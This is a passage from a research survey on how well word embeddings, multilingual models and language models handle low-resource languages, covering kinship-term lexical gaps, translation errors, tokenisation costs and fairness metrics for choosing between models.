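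The low score in the French example is poor evidence about French ideas of beauty. Four of the five words closest to *beau* are *frère*, *père*, *fils* and *oncle* (brother, father, son and uncle), probably because *beau-frère* means "brother-in-law" and *beau-père* means "father-in-law".

Because the method only compares distances within each language, it needs no vector mapping, and no rotation can repair a low score.

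The best-aligned domains were quantity, time and kinship, and the worst-aligned were the house, basic actions and technology, and motion. Number words, words for time and common kinship terms scored between 0.49 and 0.84. Among individual words, *food* scored 0.42, *dog* 0.37 and *water* 0.28, while *feather* and *branch* scored only 0.12. Thompson and colleagues found no relationship between a word's alignment and how concrete it is, meaning how far it refers to something people can see and touch.

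Kinship ranks near the top, which is odd for the standard example of a domain full of lexical gaps. One reason is that the study deliberately used concepts that are easy to translate, such as "daughter" and "son", which excludes *teina*. Another is that a word can have the expected neighbours and still have the wrong range, so high alignment doesn't make kinship terms safe to translate. Hungarian *bátya*, for example, means "elder brother", but it presumably occurs near the words for mother, father and sister, just as *brother* does in English.

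Thompson and colleagues checked their alignment scores against human ratings of how similar two translations are in meaning. The correlation was 0.33 for 201 Dutch–English pairs and 0.29 for 192 Japanese–English pairs. Alignment accounts for only about a ninth of the variation in the Dutch–English ratings. When they averaged across the words within each of 15 domains, the Dutch–English correlation rose to 0.60.

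Scores for domains are also more stable across methods than scores for single words. Karidi and colleagues calculated alignment in 16 languages with fastText and with two kinds of vectors from multilingual BERT. Word scores correlated at only about 0.5 between methods, while domain scores correlated at up to 0.93. Quantity, time and kinship again had the highest alignment. The claim that number words align better than verbs of motion is therefore fairly reliable, but the score of any one word, such as *feather*, is not.

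### Cultural difference or poor vectors?

Thompson and colleagues also found that words align better between languages whose speakers have similar cultures. They measured cultural similarity by the share of 92 non-linguistic traits that two societies have in common, such as how people get their food, whom they marry and how they organise their settlements. The relationship remained when they controlled for geographical distance and for how closely related the languages are. By domain, it was strongest for food and drink, with a correlation of 0.29. There was no clear relationship for motion and basic actions, or for emotions. A cultural explanation would predict the first result, but the second is more surprising.

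Two sets of vectors can disagree even when they represent the same language. When Thompson and colleagues compared English vectors trained on two different corpora, the average alignment of a word with itself was only 0.53, with scores ranging from 0.98 for *thirty* to 0 for *rustle*. The cause must be chance and differences in what the texts are about, even though English has more text than any other language. By this standard, 0.37 for *dog* across languages is quite high. A low score for a rarer word may mean nothing, and for a language with worse vectors than English, the highest average score one could hope for is presumably below 0.53.

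Poor vectors could even produce a link between alignment and cultural similarity. If French, German and Italian have good vectors and Kazakh and Tatar have poor ones, French will align well with German and badly with Kazakh, even if every word means the same in all five languages. French speakers are also culturally closer to German speakers than to Kazakh speakers, so better alignment would coincide with closer culture. This can't be the whole explanation, because Kazakh and Tatar would align badly with each other despite their similar cultures, which would weaken the link.

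Thompson and colleagues repeated the main analysis with vectors trained on film subtitles and on Common Crawl text, and got similar results. They also dropped languages whose Wikipedia text was of low quality, but only 20 of the 39 languages in the cultural analysis had passed that filter. Repeating the cultural analysis with those 20 led to the same conclusions, which is reassuring, but the 20 languages still have very different amounts of text. The article's main text mentions a control for the number of concepts available in each language, but none for the size of each language's Wikipedia.

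Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, avoided the problem more neatly by using 38,500 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for foreign learners. The essays were all in English and answered the same 28 prompts, with 1,100 essays from native speakers of each of 35 languages. Each group provided about the same amount of text, so none had much better vectors than the rest. The differences between the groups' essays still followed the cultural and environmental distances between the groups.

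This is good evidence that culture affects which words people use together, but it is less clear whether culture affects what the words mean. If Korean and Brazilian students answer a question about family life differently, *family* will have different neighbours in their essays, even if both groups mean the same thing by it. The effect was also modest. Two essays by speakers of the same language were only 0.018 closer on the cosine scale than two by speakers of different languages, and better writers differed less.

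Lewis and colleagues then trained vectors on the essays of each group separately, and on the Wikipedias of the 35 native languages. They sorted the words into clusters, such as foods or body parts. Distances between words in the same cluster varied less across languages than distances between words in different clusters. A borrowed vector is therefore more likely to have the right close neighbours than the right relationship to more distant topics.

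They disagree with Thompson and colleagues about concreteness. When they divided words into ten groups from abstract to concrete, the more concrete groups were more similar across languages, with a correlation of 0.82 for the Wikipedia vectors and 0.78 for the essays. They attribute the disagreement to Thompson and colleagues' use of a shorter, hand-picked word list and a limit of 100 neighbours. Karidi and colleagues, who used the same list and limit, also found no effect of concreteness, which fits that explanation.

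None of these studies covers the languages with the worst vectors. Thompson and colleagues used fewer than half of the languages in NorthEuraLex, and filtering by the quality of Wikipedia text tends to remove small languages. NorthEuraLex doesn't include languages of sub-Saharan Africa such as Yorùbá and Twi. The smallest language in Karidi and colleagues' sample is Estonian, which has about a million speakers and a large Wikipedia. A low score for a language such as Twi would be impossible to interpret without better vectors. The essay method avoids this problem because it needs no text in the native language, but it needs many speakers who take an English exam.

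### Finding lexical gaps

Alignment scores are a doubtful way to find lexical gaps. Karidi and colleagues compared theirs with Khishigsuren and colleagues' data on kinship, but they describe the results inconsistently. In their introduction, they report a substantial correlation for contextual vectors but not for the other measures, while in their discussion they say that all the neighbour-based measures work. Their benchmark is also odd because it counts the gaps that two languages share, so two languages that each had a word for every concept would score zero.

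Jung and colleagues approached the problem more directly, using emotion words in Korean and English. They used vectors from language models trained on both languages to find each word's nearest neighbour in the other language. If *sad* has a Korean equivalent, the nearest Korean word should be very close to it, whereas a word with no equivalent (a gap word) should be further from everything. Gap words had more distant neighbours in at least 94% of the 4,000 variants they tried. A classifier built on these distances identified 18 of 19 Korean gap words and 26 of 27 English ones. One of the two it missed was *lovesick*, perhaps because the model splits it into pieces.

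It also flagged a fair number of words that do have equivalents, so bilingual speakers would still have to check its list. The method was tested only on two large languages, and it depends on a model that works well in both. Few low-resource languages have such a model.

Khishigsuren and colleagues used hardly any text to identify 37,370 gaps in the kinship vocabulary of 699 languages. They started from a 1970 survey in which the anthropologist George Murdock recorded how hundreds of languages classify relatives. If the survey classes a language as having words for elder brother, elder sister and younger sibling, that language has no separate word for "younger brother". The team then added words from Wiktionary and from native speakers. Native speakers checked the gaps inferred from Wiktionary and found 99.7% of them correct. The method works because a few attributes, such as sex, relative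 age and line of descent, define every kinship term. Jung and colleagues point out that there is no agreed scheme of this sort for emotions.

### Databases organised around English

Many multilingual dictionaries have no way to record that a language lacks a word for a concept. The first version of the Open Multilingual Wordnet, from the early 2010s, links words across languages through a list of English word meanings. Swahili *mchele* (uncooked rice) and *wali* (cooked rice) and Japanese *kome* (uncooked rice) and *gohan* (cooked rice) all link to *rice*. A program looking for a Japanese translation of *mchele* can therefore return *gohan*.

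Bella and colleagues estimated how much such designs leave out. They took 32 concepts from six domains in which languages are known to differ, and a reference list of how the words of nine languages correspond. The list records equivalents, wider and narrower terms, and gaps. They then worked out what share of these correspondences the format of each database could express:

| Database | Organised around | Share it can express |
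|---|---|---|
| Open Multilingual Wordnet, first version | English | 68% for English, 49–51% for Asian languages |
| IndoWordNet | Hindi | 75–76% for Indian languages, 59–68% for others |
| BabelNet | no single language | 77–83% |
| Open Multilingual Wordnet, second version | no single language | 86–92% |

These percentages describe the formats, so adding more words to the first database would not raise its score. The concepts were chosen to be difficult, and the loss for a typical word is presumably much smaller. The table also suggests that the problem is not specific to English, since a database organised around Hindi favours Indian languages. Newer formats, including that of the team's own database, the Universal Knowledge Core, largely solve the problem, but somebody still has to enter the gaps. In 2022 Khishigsuren and colleagues knew of no finished resource that used the second wordnet's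 new capabilities.

### The elder brother who is younger

On 20 December 2021, Khishigsuren and colleagues used Google Translate to translate "My brother is three years younger than me" into five languages. The Hungarian, Japanese, Korean and Mongolian translations meant "My *elder* brother is three years younger than me." The Korean word, *hyeong*, also implies that the speaker is male. Only the Russian translation was correct, because Russian has a general word for "brother".

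Hungarian also has *testvér* ("sibling"), which would have been less precise but true. Mongolian has no such word, so a translator has to choose between an elder and a younger brother. In this sentence, the word *younger* shows which to choose. "My brother called" doesn't indicate which brother is older, so even a good human translator would have to ask or guess.

To measure such errors, the team translated 50 English sentences with kinship terms into the same five languages. They arranged kinship concepts in a hierarchy and counted the steps between the intended meaning and the meaning of the translation. From "elder brother" to "younger brother" is two steps, one up to "brother" and one down again. The last column here follows from the others, assuming one gap per sentence:

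| Translation into | Gaps | Average distance, sentences with a gap | Average distance, all sentences | Average distance, sentences without a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 6 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Japanese | 13 | 1.06 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Korean | 12 | 1.58 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Hungarian | 19 | 1.31 | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| Mongolian | 12 | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.05 |

In every language, sentences with a gap came out worse than the rest, so gaps do cause errors. Khishigsuren and colleagues suggest that Russian did best because it has fewer gaps, but the table doesn't support this as a general explanation, since Japanese has more gaps than Mongolian and about a third of the average distance. Mongolian stands out for its errors in sentences without a gap, where the system often chose the wrong relative even though Mongolian has a suitable term, probably because Google had less Mongolian text to train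 on. More text would probably help with those sentences, but it can't add words that Mongolian lacks.

These results are now five years old. Bella and colleagues report that by 2024, translation tools had begun to offer the correct *brother* sentence as a second or third alternative. They also report a similar error with rice, where "This rice is tasty" became a Swahili sentence about tasty raw rice. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the 50-sentence test on a current system.

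### Kinship terms in newer language models

There are recent tests of whether language models use kinship terms correctly in their own writing, which is a related skill. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Recognized but Not Produced*, asked five open-weight models for birthday greetings and wedding invitations in Hindi, Tamil and Korean. The prompts named the relative exactly, for example "my father's elder brother", so the models had no ambiguity to resolve. For two of the models, the researchers also presented the same relationships as multiple-choice questions with four options:

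| Model | Wrote a correct term | Picked the correct term |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 72% | – |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 49% | – |
| Sarvam-M | 40% | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 35% | 91% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24% | 78% |

A multiple-choice test would thus have made the models look much more accurate, partly because the wrong options were not closely related to the right one. The most informative errors were in Hindi, which has separate words for relatives on the father's and the mother's side. Over five such pairs, GPT-OSS-120B was 90 percentage points more accurate for the father's side. For a mother's mother it wrote *dadiji*, the word for a father's mother. The gap was only 3 points for GLM-5.1, so newer models can largely avoid this mistake.

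Some of the low scores have other causes. Llama wrote all 162 of its Korean messages in Latin letters, and each counted as wrong. Without Korean, its score would be 37%. The scoring program searched each message for a term on a list. It therefore rejected valid regional forms that weren't on the list and accepted messages that contained a wrong term next to the right one. The test did not include the leading commercial models.

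Adeeba, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual in Name Only*, had GPT-5.1, Qwen-3-Max and DeepSeek-3.1 write 93 stories in Urdu in November 2025, and native speakers marked the errors. Among sentences that contradicted their context, the most common fault was a wrong kinship term. In one DeepSeek story, the characters visit the mother's family and meet a grandmother called *dādī ammā*, the term for a father's mother. They also fault another story because a man calls his sister's son *bhānjā*, but that term is correct by their own definition. They give no separate rate for kinship errors, and contradictions of context were a small share of all errors, much less common than ordinary grammar mistakes.

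## Do the gaps persist in current models, and do they reach speakers?

Contextual models, text-embedding models and large language models have now replaced static vectors in many uses. For the larger African languages, the gap with English has almost closed on some tasks but remains wide on others. Good experimental evidence shows that poor embeddings make some tools worse, but there is much less evidence of how this harms the people who use them.

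### Multilingual BERT

Alabi and colleagues tested multilingual BERT on finding names, which search engines and news archives use to link articles about the same person or place. They marked the dates, places, organisations and people in a Yorùbá news corpus of about 26,000 tokens, trained the model on 70% of it and tested it on 20%. The F-score was 27, against 66 for the same experiment in English. They then took another copy of the model, trained it further on plain Yorùbá text with a Yorùbá vocabulary, and repeated the test:

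| | Dates | Places | Organisations | People | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.6 | 33.9 | 12.1 | 5.7 | 27.1 |
| After further training on Yorùbá | 67.0 | 71.5 | 40.4 | 49.4 | 60.1 |

The original model missed almost every personal name. Both versions had the same labelled examples and test, so the improvement must come from the extra Yorùbá text and the new vocabulary. The test portion had only 368 tokens in names or dates, but a 33-point difference is much too large to be chance.

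Wu and Dredze (2020), in *Are All Languages Created Equal in Multilingual BERT?*, ran a similar test in 99 languages, with examples that a program had extracted from Wikipedia. They compared multilingual BERT with an older system that did not use BERT. These are some of the average F-scores, grouped by the size of each language's Wikipedia:

| Size of Wikipedia | Languages | Older system | Multilingual BERT |
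|---|---|---|---|
| 6–11 MB | 4 | 93.1 | 82.2 |
| 11–22 MB | 6 | 91.6 | 81.3 |
| 22–44 MB | 19 | 83.2 | 77.4 |
| 44–88 MB | 12 | 88.0 | 85.8 |
| 177–354 MB | 15 | 84.7 | 91.3 |
| 15.5 GB (English) | 1 | 91.8 | 84.6 |

The scores can be compared within each row but not down a column, because the test sentences differ between languages and seem to be easier in the smallest Wikipedias. On average, developers working with the 29 smallest languages would have done better without BERT.

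BERT scored 80.5 for Yorùbá on this Wikipedia-based test, against 27 on the news corpus. The Wikipedia examples resemble BERT's training text, while the news articles were new to it. A benchmark built from Wikipedia can therefore make a model look much better than it will be in use.

To test whether small languages suffered from sharing a model with a hundred others, Wu and Dredze trained separate BERT models for Latvian, Afrikaans, Mongolian and Yorùbá. They found that sharing had helped. Mongolian scored 64.7 with the shared model and at most 58.9 with its own. For Yorùbá, the best of four separate models almost matched the shared one, but the other three scored between 71 and 73. Training Afrikaans together with Dutch, its closest large relative, raised the score by a point over the equivalent model trained on Afrikaans alone. The largest languages, such as English, did worse with the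 shared model.

Wu and Dredze also found that each doubling of the number of labelled examples went with a rise of about 3 points in a language's score. Once they allowed for this, a larger Wikipedia no longer predicted a higher score. They warn that this analysis can't establish causes, and the two factors are hard to separate because the labelled examples also came from Wikipedia. Even so, a language with good embeddings can have poor tools because it lacks labelled examples.

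### Text-embedding models

The most detailed recent figures for African languages come from Uemura, Zhang and Adelani (2025), in *AfriMTEB and AfriE5*, whose benchmark covers 59 languages. One of its tests has the same passages and questions in every language, so the scores are comparable. The model has to find the passage that answers a question. These are the scores, out of 100, for a commercial model from Google and a widely used open one:

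| Language | Gemini Embedding | mE5 |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 92.7 | 87.0 |
| Amharic | 91.1 | 81.1 |
| Zulu | 86.6 | 78.0 |
| Hausa | 86.5 | 77.5 |
| Xhosa | 86.3 | 77.6 |
| Kinyarwanda | 86.0 | 76.9 |
| Igbo | 80.3 | 73.7 |
| Yorùbá | 75.0 | 63.0 |
| Oromo | 68.2 | 66.3 |

There are no English scores for comparison, but Swahili is at most 7 points below the maximum score with the Google model, so it can't be far behind English. The spread among the African languages is much larger, at 24 points for each model, and doesn't follow the number of speakers. Yorùbá scores well below Xhosa and Kinyarwanda, which have far fewer speakers. Its missing accents may again be part of the reason.

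Larger models are not always better. In the full benchmark, the open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged between 50 and 52, while mE5, with under a billion, averaged 61. *MMTEB* (2025), a benchmark with more than 500 tasks, found the same pattern worldwide, with large models leading in English but doing worse than smaller multilingual ones in low-resource settings. A developer who chooses the top model in an English ranking may therefore give Swahili speakers worse search results than a smaller model would.

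The choice of model matters even more among small models. Google's EmbeddingGemma averaged 10.6 on the passage test across the nine languages, against 75.7 for mE5. Uemura and colleagues note that some open models are sensitive to the exact input format, which they did not tune exhaustively, so EmbeddingGemma's score may be too low.

The gap also appears when people use text to search for images. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) reports that the right item comes first at least 30 percentage points less often for low-resource languages than for languages such as English and French. For many other languages, how well current models perform is unknown. *Dataset Scarcity Limits Robust Evaluation of Multilingual Embedding Models* (2026), which examines the Slavic languages, argues that the test data for many low-resource settings are too sparse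 or repetitive to support firm conclusions.

### Documents in more than one language

Search systems often represent a whole document with one vector, even when it covers several subjects. One example is a newspaper page, especially where papers print articles in two languages. In *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026) tested whether the articles on such a page influence its vector equally.

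They collected Wikipedia articles on the same topics in six languages, each between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens long, and joined three to six of them into one document. They did this in every possible order, so that each article appeared equally often in each position. They then calculated the cosine σ between the vector of the whole document and the vector of each article on its own. A regression gave the average effect of position:

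$$\sigma = \beta_0 + \sum_{p=2}^{n}\beta_p\, I(\text{article is in position } p) + \varepsilon$$

Here *n* is the number of articles, β₀ is the average cosine for the first article, and β₂, β₃ and so on are the differences for later positions. *I* is 1 if the article is in that position and 0 otherwise, and ε is the remaining error. If position made no difference, every β after the first would be zero. The following averages come from adding up their coefficients for documents with three articles in the same language:

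| Language | mGTE, first article | mGTE, third article | jina-v3, first article | jina-v3, third article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Chinese | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| German | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| Italian | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Korean | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Hindi | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

mGTE gives a Hindi document a vector close to that of its first article, while an English document's vector reflects its articles more evenly. In mixed documents, English articles were well represented even in later positions. When two English articles followed a Hindi one, the average cosine similarity to the document vector was 0.72 for the Hindi article and 0.67 for the last English one. Schuhmacher and colleagues then adjusted the model to spread its attention equally across the document. Later English articles now influenced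 the vector more than the first article did, which suggests that the bias toward English is separate from the bias toward the first article.

The study describes this as a disadvantage for lower-resource languages, but German and Italian, which have plenty of text, fared as badly as Korean and Hindi. None of the six languages is low-resource in the way that Twi or Erzya is. The effect also depends on length. With six Hindi articles in mGTE, the last had almost the same cosine as the first. The study measured only cosines, so it doesn't show how often a search would miss the page.

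### Do better embeddings give better results?

An error in an embedding model affects users only when it changes the output of a system that uses the model. Suppose the page that answers a question has a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the question, and the best of the other pages has 0.76. If an error lowers the right page's score to 0.77, that page still ranks first. If the score falls to 0.74, the page ranks second, and a chatbot that reads only the top result will answer from the wrong page. Similarly, a moderation filter divides the vector space into regions for acceptable and abusive posts, so an error matters only when it moves a post across the boundary. A program that looks for names will miss a person whose name has a vector like that of an ordinary word.

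A weak embedding can therefore do no harm, or a lot, and the only way to find out is to change the embedding and measure the task. Uemura and colleagues did this. They trained mE5 further on about 60,000 machine-translated sentence pairs in the nine African languages, called the result AfriE5, and ran both models on the same tests. The intervals come from resampling the languages:

| Task | Change in score | 95% interval |
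|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | +4.5 | 3.8 to 5.2 |
| Sentiment | +3.7 | 2.1 to 5.4 |
| Finding the passage that answers a question | +2.0 | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| Emotions | +1.3 | 0.3 to 2.3 |
| News topics | +0.6 | −0.1 to 1.3 |
| Hate speech | +0.2 | −1.2 to 1.4 |
| What a user wants (such as "freeze account") | 0.0 | −1.4 to 1.5 |

Changing the embeddings clearly improved results on some tasks and made no measurable difference to others. The largest gain was on the type of sentence pair used in training, but the benefit extended to sentiment and passage search. The change did little to reduce the differences between languages. On the passage test, the gap between Swahili and Yorùbá fell only from 24 points to 23.

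Other experiments of this kind found larger effects. *Less is More* (2026) reports that training on 10,000 rough, machine-made pairs raised the accuracy of Armenian search by over 20%. In the study of picture search, changing the text encoder recovered a substantial part of the loss for low-resource languages without harming the larger ones. Basoz and colleagues changed only the examples used in the last stage of training. Their best method matched human similarity ratings better for Hausa, but worse for Korean, than training on English examples did. This is good evidence that the training affects languages differently, although similarity ratings do not directly measure how well a service works for speakers.

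Better embeddings therefore improve results, at least on benchmarks and for some tasks, but they may not explain most of the gap between languages. Tables that list languages side by side, like the one for Gemini Embedding, can't isolate the effect of embeddings, because a language with poor embeddings usually also has fewer labelled examples, less text to search and less testing by developers. The best evidence on this is the Yorùbá name test, where further training closed 33 points of the 39-point gap between Yorùbá and English. The English test used different text, so the proportion is only a rough guide.

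### Large language models

Large language models have narrowed the gap most on tasks where the model only has to understand a text. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) gives results for 14 African languages on seven tasks. Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. Every model still did better in English than it averaged across the African languages, and translation was harder than the other tasks because the model also has to write the language. Gemini 2.0 is now old, so current models may well have closed more of the gap.

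A newer test, *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), covers translation in 30 languages by 53 models released between May 2024 and June 2026. Each model translated English sentences into another language and back. Three language models then compared the original English with the back-translation to judge how much of the meaning had survived. Three professional linguists rated 300 of the results to check these judgements.

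Translations lost much more of the meaning in languages with little data than in the best-supported ones, although the difference narrowed with successive models. In the smallest languages, the translations were still too poor for Burkert and colleagues to use as sample text in another part of the study. Across languages, translation quality correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl. English makes up 41% of that archive, while Fijian and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, make up about 0.0001% each.

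The test probably gives too favourable a picture of small languages in general. Burkert and colleagues included only languages with a settled spelling and a recognised standard, a requirement that rules out Kurdish and would rule out Nahuatl. A round trip also can't show which half introduced an error, and errors in the two halves may cancel out.

The same study tested whether models could spot grammatical errors of kinds that don't exist in English, using sentences that linguists wrote with and without such errors. Most models did little better than chance, even in languages they translated competently, and they mostly erred by accepting bad sentences. The best model scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores are low partly because the linguists kept the sentences that current models found hardest. Still, they are a reason for caution about using a language model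 to check spelling and grammar or to clean training text in a small language.

In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) also found a steep drop when they translated passages through sequences of languages and back to English. The leading open models scored above 88 out of 100 with large languages but below 50 with low-resource ones. A translation normally needs 80 to be considered usable. An ordinary message would probably be translated better, because the passages were deliberately difficult, with slang, academic abstracts and implied meanings, and errors can build up over a sequence.

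Skorobogat and colleagues also argue that popular multilingual benchmarks make the gap between languages look smaller than it is. Scores on a set of translated competition mathematics problems correlated at 0.94 with scores on a similar English test. When they examined one model's mistakes in French, Russian and Thai, all were failures of reasoning rather than misreadings of the question. The models also did nearly all their reasoning in English. A higher score on such a test may therefore mean that a model has become better at mathematics, with no change in its Thai. They support their alternative with a correlation of 0.94 between round-trip scores and the ratings of real users. But this correlation is based on six model variants and seven large languages, so we can infer little about whether the scores would match the ratings of people who use small languages.

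Language models also judge text, for instance when a company uses one to check another model's answers before users see them. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) tested such judges in 23 languages and found them more lenient in languages with fewer resources. If a company accepts every answer that scores above a single cut-off, the share it accepts can differ by up to 43 percentage points between languages. Two newer judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, had gaps of 20 and 33 points on safety questions. Both were among the most lenient in Hindi and among the strictest in English. An unsafe answer that the check would stop in English may therefore reach a Hindi speaker, and the Hindi service would look better than the English one in the company's figures.

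### Costs and harms to speakers

The best-documented effect on speakers is the price. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and companies usually charge developers by the token. Words in a language that was rare in the training text tend to break into more pieces. *The African Language Tax* (2026) gives the number of tokens relative to English:

| Language | OpenAI (o200k) | Llama 3.1 | Llama 4 | Gemma 4 |
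|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.18 | 1.38 | 1.18 | 1.22 |
| Hausa | 1.35 | 1.72 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Swahili | 1.54 | 2.00 | 1.73 | 1.70 |
| Yorùbá | 1.85 | 2.35 | 2.15 | 2.07 |
| Zulu | 2.26 | 2.87 | 2.58 | 2.59 |
| Amharic | 7.37 | 9.67 | 3.05 | 2.47 |

At the same price per token, a service in Amharic would cost over seven times as much to run with OpenAI's method as one in English. Answers would also take longer, and the model could process only about a seventh as much text at once. The change between Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 shows that developers can reduce this cost considerably. Users of a free chatbot don't pay by the token, but they may still get slower replies and reach their limits sooner.

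For moderation, there are test scores but no record of what happened to real posts. In Uemura and colleagues' benchmark, a simple classifier used Gemini Embedding's vectors to label posts as hateful, abusive or neutral. It scored 74 in Swahili but 45 in Zulu and 39 in Xhosa. Random guessing would score about 33 if the three labels were equally common. The posts differ between languages, so some of the gap may come from harder examples. But a platform that relied on this classifier in Xhosa would leave up a lot of abuse and remove many harmless posts. Large platforms probably use stronger systems, but they rarely publish error rates by language.

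Claims about more serious harm tend to rest on plausible reasoning. In *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, Khanna and Li (2025) warn that machine translation may put lives at risk when asylum seekers can't state their case in a language the system handles well, but they don't describe a particular applicant. Their data compare how strong each of 7,613 languages is among its speakers with how much of it exists online. They class 27% of the languages as "Invisible Giants", which they describe as strong in daily life, almost absent online and spoken by millions. But the category includes any language above the median for strength and below it for online presence. That is about 2,000 languages, and only a few hundred in the world have even one million speakers.

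The asylum example is still a reasonable worry because current models lose so much meaning in the smallest languages. A wrong date or relative in a translated statement could make an applicant seem to contradict an earlier account. To find out how often this happens, researchers would need the original recordings, the machine translations and a human interpreter to compare them.

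## When is a quality gap between languages unfair, and how can it be measured?

A gap in quality is not automatically unfair. When Alabi and colleagues tested multilingual BERT on finding names, it scored 66 in English and 27 in Yorùbá. One critic may object to the difference, another to the low Yorùbá score regardless of the English score, and a third to the number of people affected. Each objection requires a different measure, and which system counts as fairer can depend on the measure used.

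Ramesh, Sitaram and Choudhury (2023), in *Fairness in Language Models Beyond English*, distinguish allocational harms, where groups get unequal resources or opportunities, from representational harms, where a system misrepresents or ignores a group. They count a model's worse performance in low-resource languages as an allocational harm. Most of the measures below deal with allocational harm, but the argument about epistemic injustice mainly concerns representation.

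### Choosing between models

Choudhury and Deshpande (2021), in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, ask how an engineer should choose between multilingual models. If one model does at least as well as the others in every language, the choice is easy. Usually no model does, and then the engineer needs a rule. Here are four models with invented scores:

| Model | Language 1 (90 million speakers) | Language 2 (9 million) | Language 3 (1 million) | Rule that selects it |
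|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 50 | 30 | Highest average per speaker |
| B | 80 | 75 | 40 | Highest average per language |
| C | 65 | 60 | 55 | Highest score for the worst-off language |
| D | 45 | 45 | 45 | Equal scores |

Equal performance is the simplest ideal. *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (2025) defines a fair translation model as one with nearly identical performance for all source languages. None of the models it tested on European Parliament debates met this standard, and Lithuanian was the worst-translated language. But choosing the most equal model would mean choosing model D, which is worse than model C for speakers of every language. Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection. Choudhury and Deshpande accept equal accuracy as a long-term goal but reject it as a rule for choosing between models, partly for this reason.

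They favour the rule that selects model C, which they take from the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls argued that inequalities in a society's institutions are just only if they benefit its worst-off members. They also show that someone who cares only about total benefit could arrive at the same rule. Suppose the engineer wants the highest weighted average of the scores *a*, but doesn't know what weight *w* each language will deserve once the model is in use. A cautious engineer assumes the least favourable weights, which put everything on the lowest score:

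$$\max_{a}\,\min_{w}\sum_j w_j a_j = \max_{a}\,\min_j a_j$$

This works only if the engineer knows nothing about the weights. In practice, engineers know roughly how many people speak each language, which narrows the range of possible weights and gives the worst-off language less protection.

The rule can also be very expensive. It prefers scores of 51 and 60 to scores of 50 and 90, so it accepts a loss of 30 points in one language for a gain of one point in another. Choudhury and Deshpande applied it to published results on nine tasks, and on three of them it replaced XLM-R, the model with the best average, with a model called MMTE:

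| Task | XLM-R, average | XLM-R, lowest language | MMTE, average | MMTE, lowest language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 72.6 | 15.9 | 72.3 | 43.1 |
| Answering questions | 65.1 | 31.9 | 58.1 | 49.9 |
| Finding names | 65.4 | 1.3 | 58.3 | 3.9 |

For parts of speech, MMTE is clearly the better choice, since its lowest score is 27 points higher and its average only 0.3 points lower. For names, its average is seven points lower, and its lowest score is 3.9 instead of 1.3, both too low to be useful. Choudhury and Deshpande recommend examining such outliers before applying any rule. If all the world's languages were included, the lowest score would be close to zero for every model, so comparing models by their lowest scores would hardly distinguish them.

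According to Choudhury and Deshpande, most developers use the average across languages and seldom explain why. This average gives a language with a million speakers the same weight as one with 90 million. Choudhury and Deshpande also treat languages, not people, as the recipients of fairness, and they admit that this is partly because benchmarks test languages. A measure centred on people would have to account for which tools they need. For speakers of some languages, a predictive keyboard may be far more useful than a program that labels parts of speech.

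### Whose concepts can a system express?

A system could satisfy any of these rules and still be unable to represent *teina*. If every test sentence is translated from English, a model can score equally well in English and Māori without having to handle a concept that English lacks.

Bella and colleagues therefore appeal to epistemic justice. The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term "epistemic injustice" for wrongs done to people in their capacity as knowers. One form, hermeneutical injustice, occurs when people can't make an experience understood because the shared vocabulary has no concept for it. Her best-known example is sexual harassment before the term existed. The corresponding complaint about language technology is that it makes speakers fit what they mean into the categories of a larger language. The first version of the Open Multilingual Wordnet does this by design, because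 it links words through English meanings.

The comparison with Fricker's example is imperfect because women who suffered harassment often had no word for it themselves, whereas Māori speakers have *teina* and use it with each other. The software lacks the concept, so the injustice arises mainly where people have to communicate through the software, for instance in a translated statement to an official. The argument covers something that average scores don't measure, but it gives no way to compare a missing kinship term with, say, a ten-point drop in search quality.

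Bella and colleagues also call unbiasedness a "deceptive goal", because every system reflects some point of view. They would ask instead which biases hurt groups that are already vulnerable. This is a sensible priority, but it means a bias score alone cannot show whether a system is fair.

### Global utility

Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, offer a measure that includes both the average per speaker and the average per language. They first divide a system's performance in a language *l* by the best performance possible, which gives a utility *u_l* between 0 and 1. They then weight each language by its number of speakers *n_l*, raised to a power τ:

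$$M_\tau = \sum_l d_l\,u_l, \qquad d_l = \frac{n_l^{\tau}}{\sum_{k} n_{k}^{\tau}}$$

With τ = 1, every speaker counts equally. With τ = 0, every language counts equally, because any number to the power 0 is 1. These are the results for models A and B from the invented example, multiplied by 100:

| τ | Weights of the three languages | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90%, 9%, 1% | 87.6 | 79.2 |
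| 0.4 | 64%, 25%, 11% | 74.7 | 74.5 |
| 0 | 33% each | 57.3 | 65.0 |

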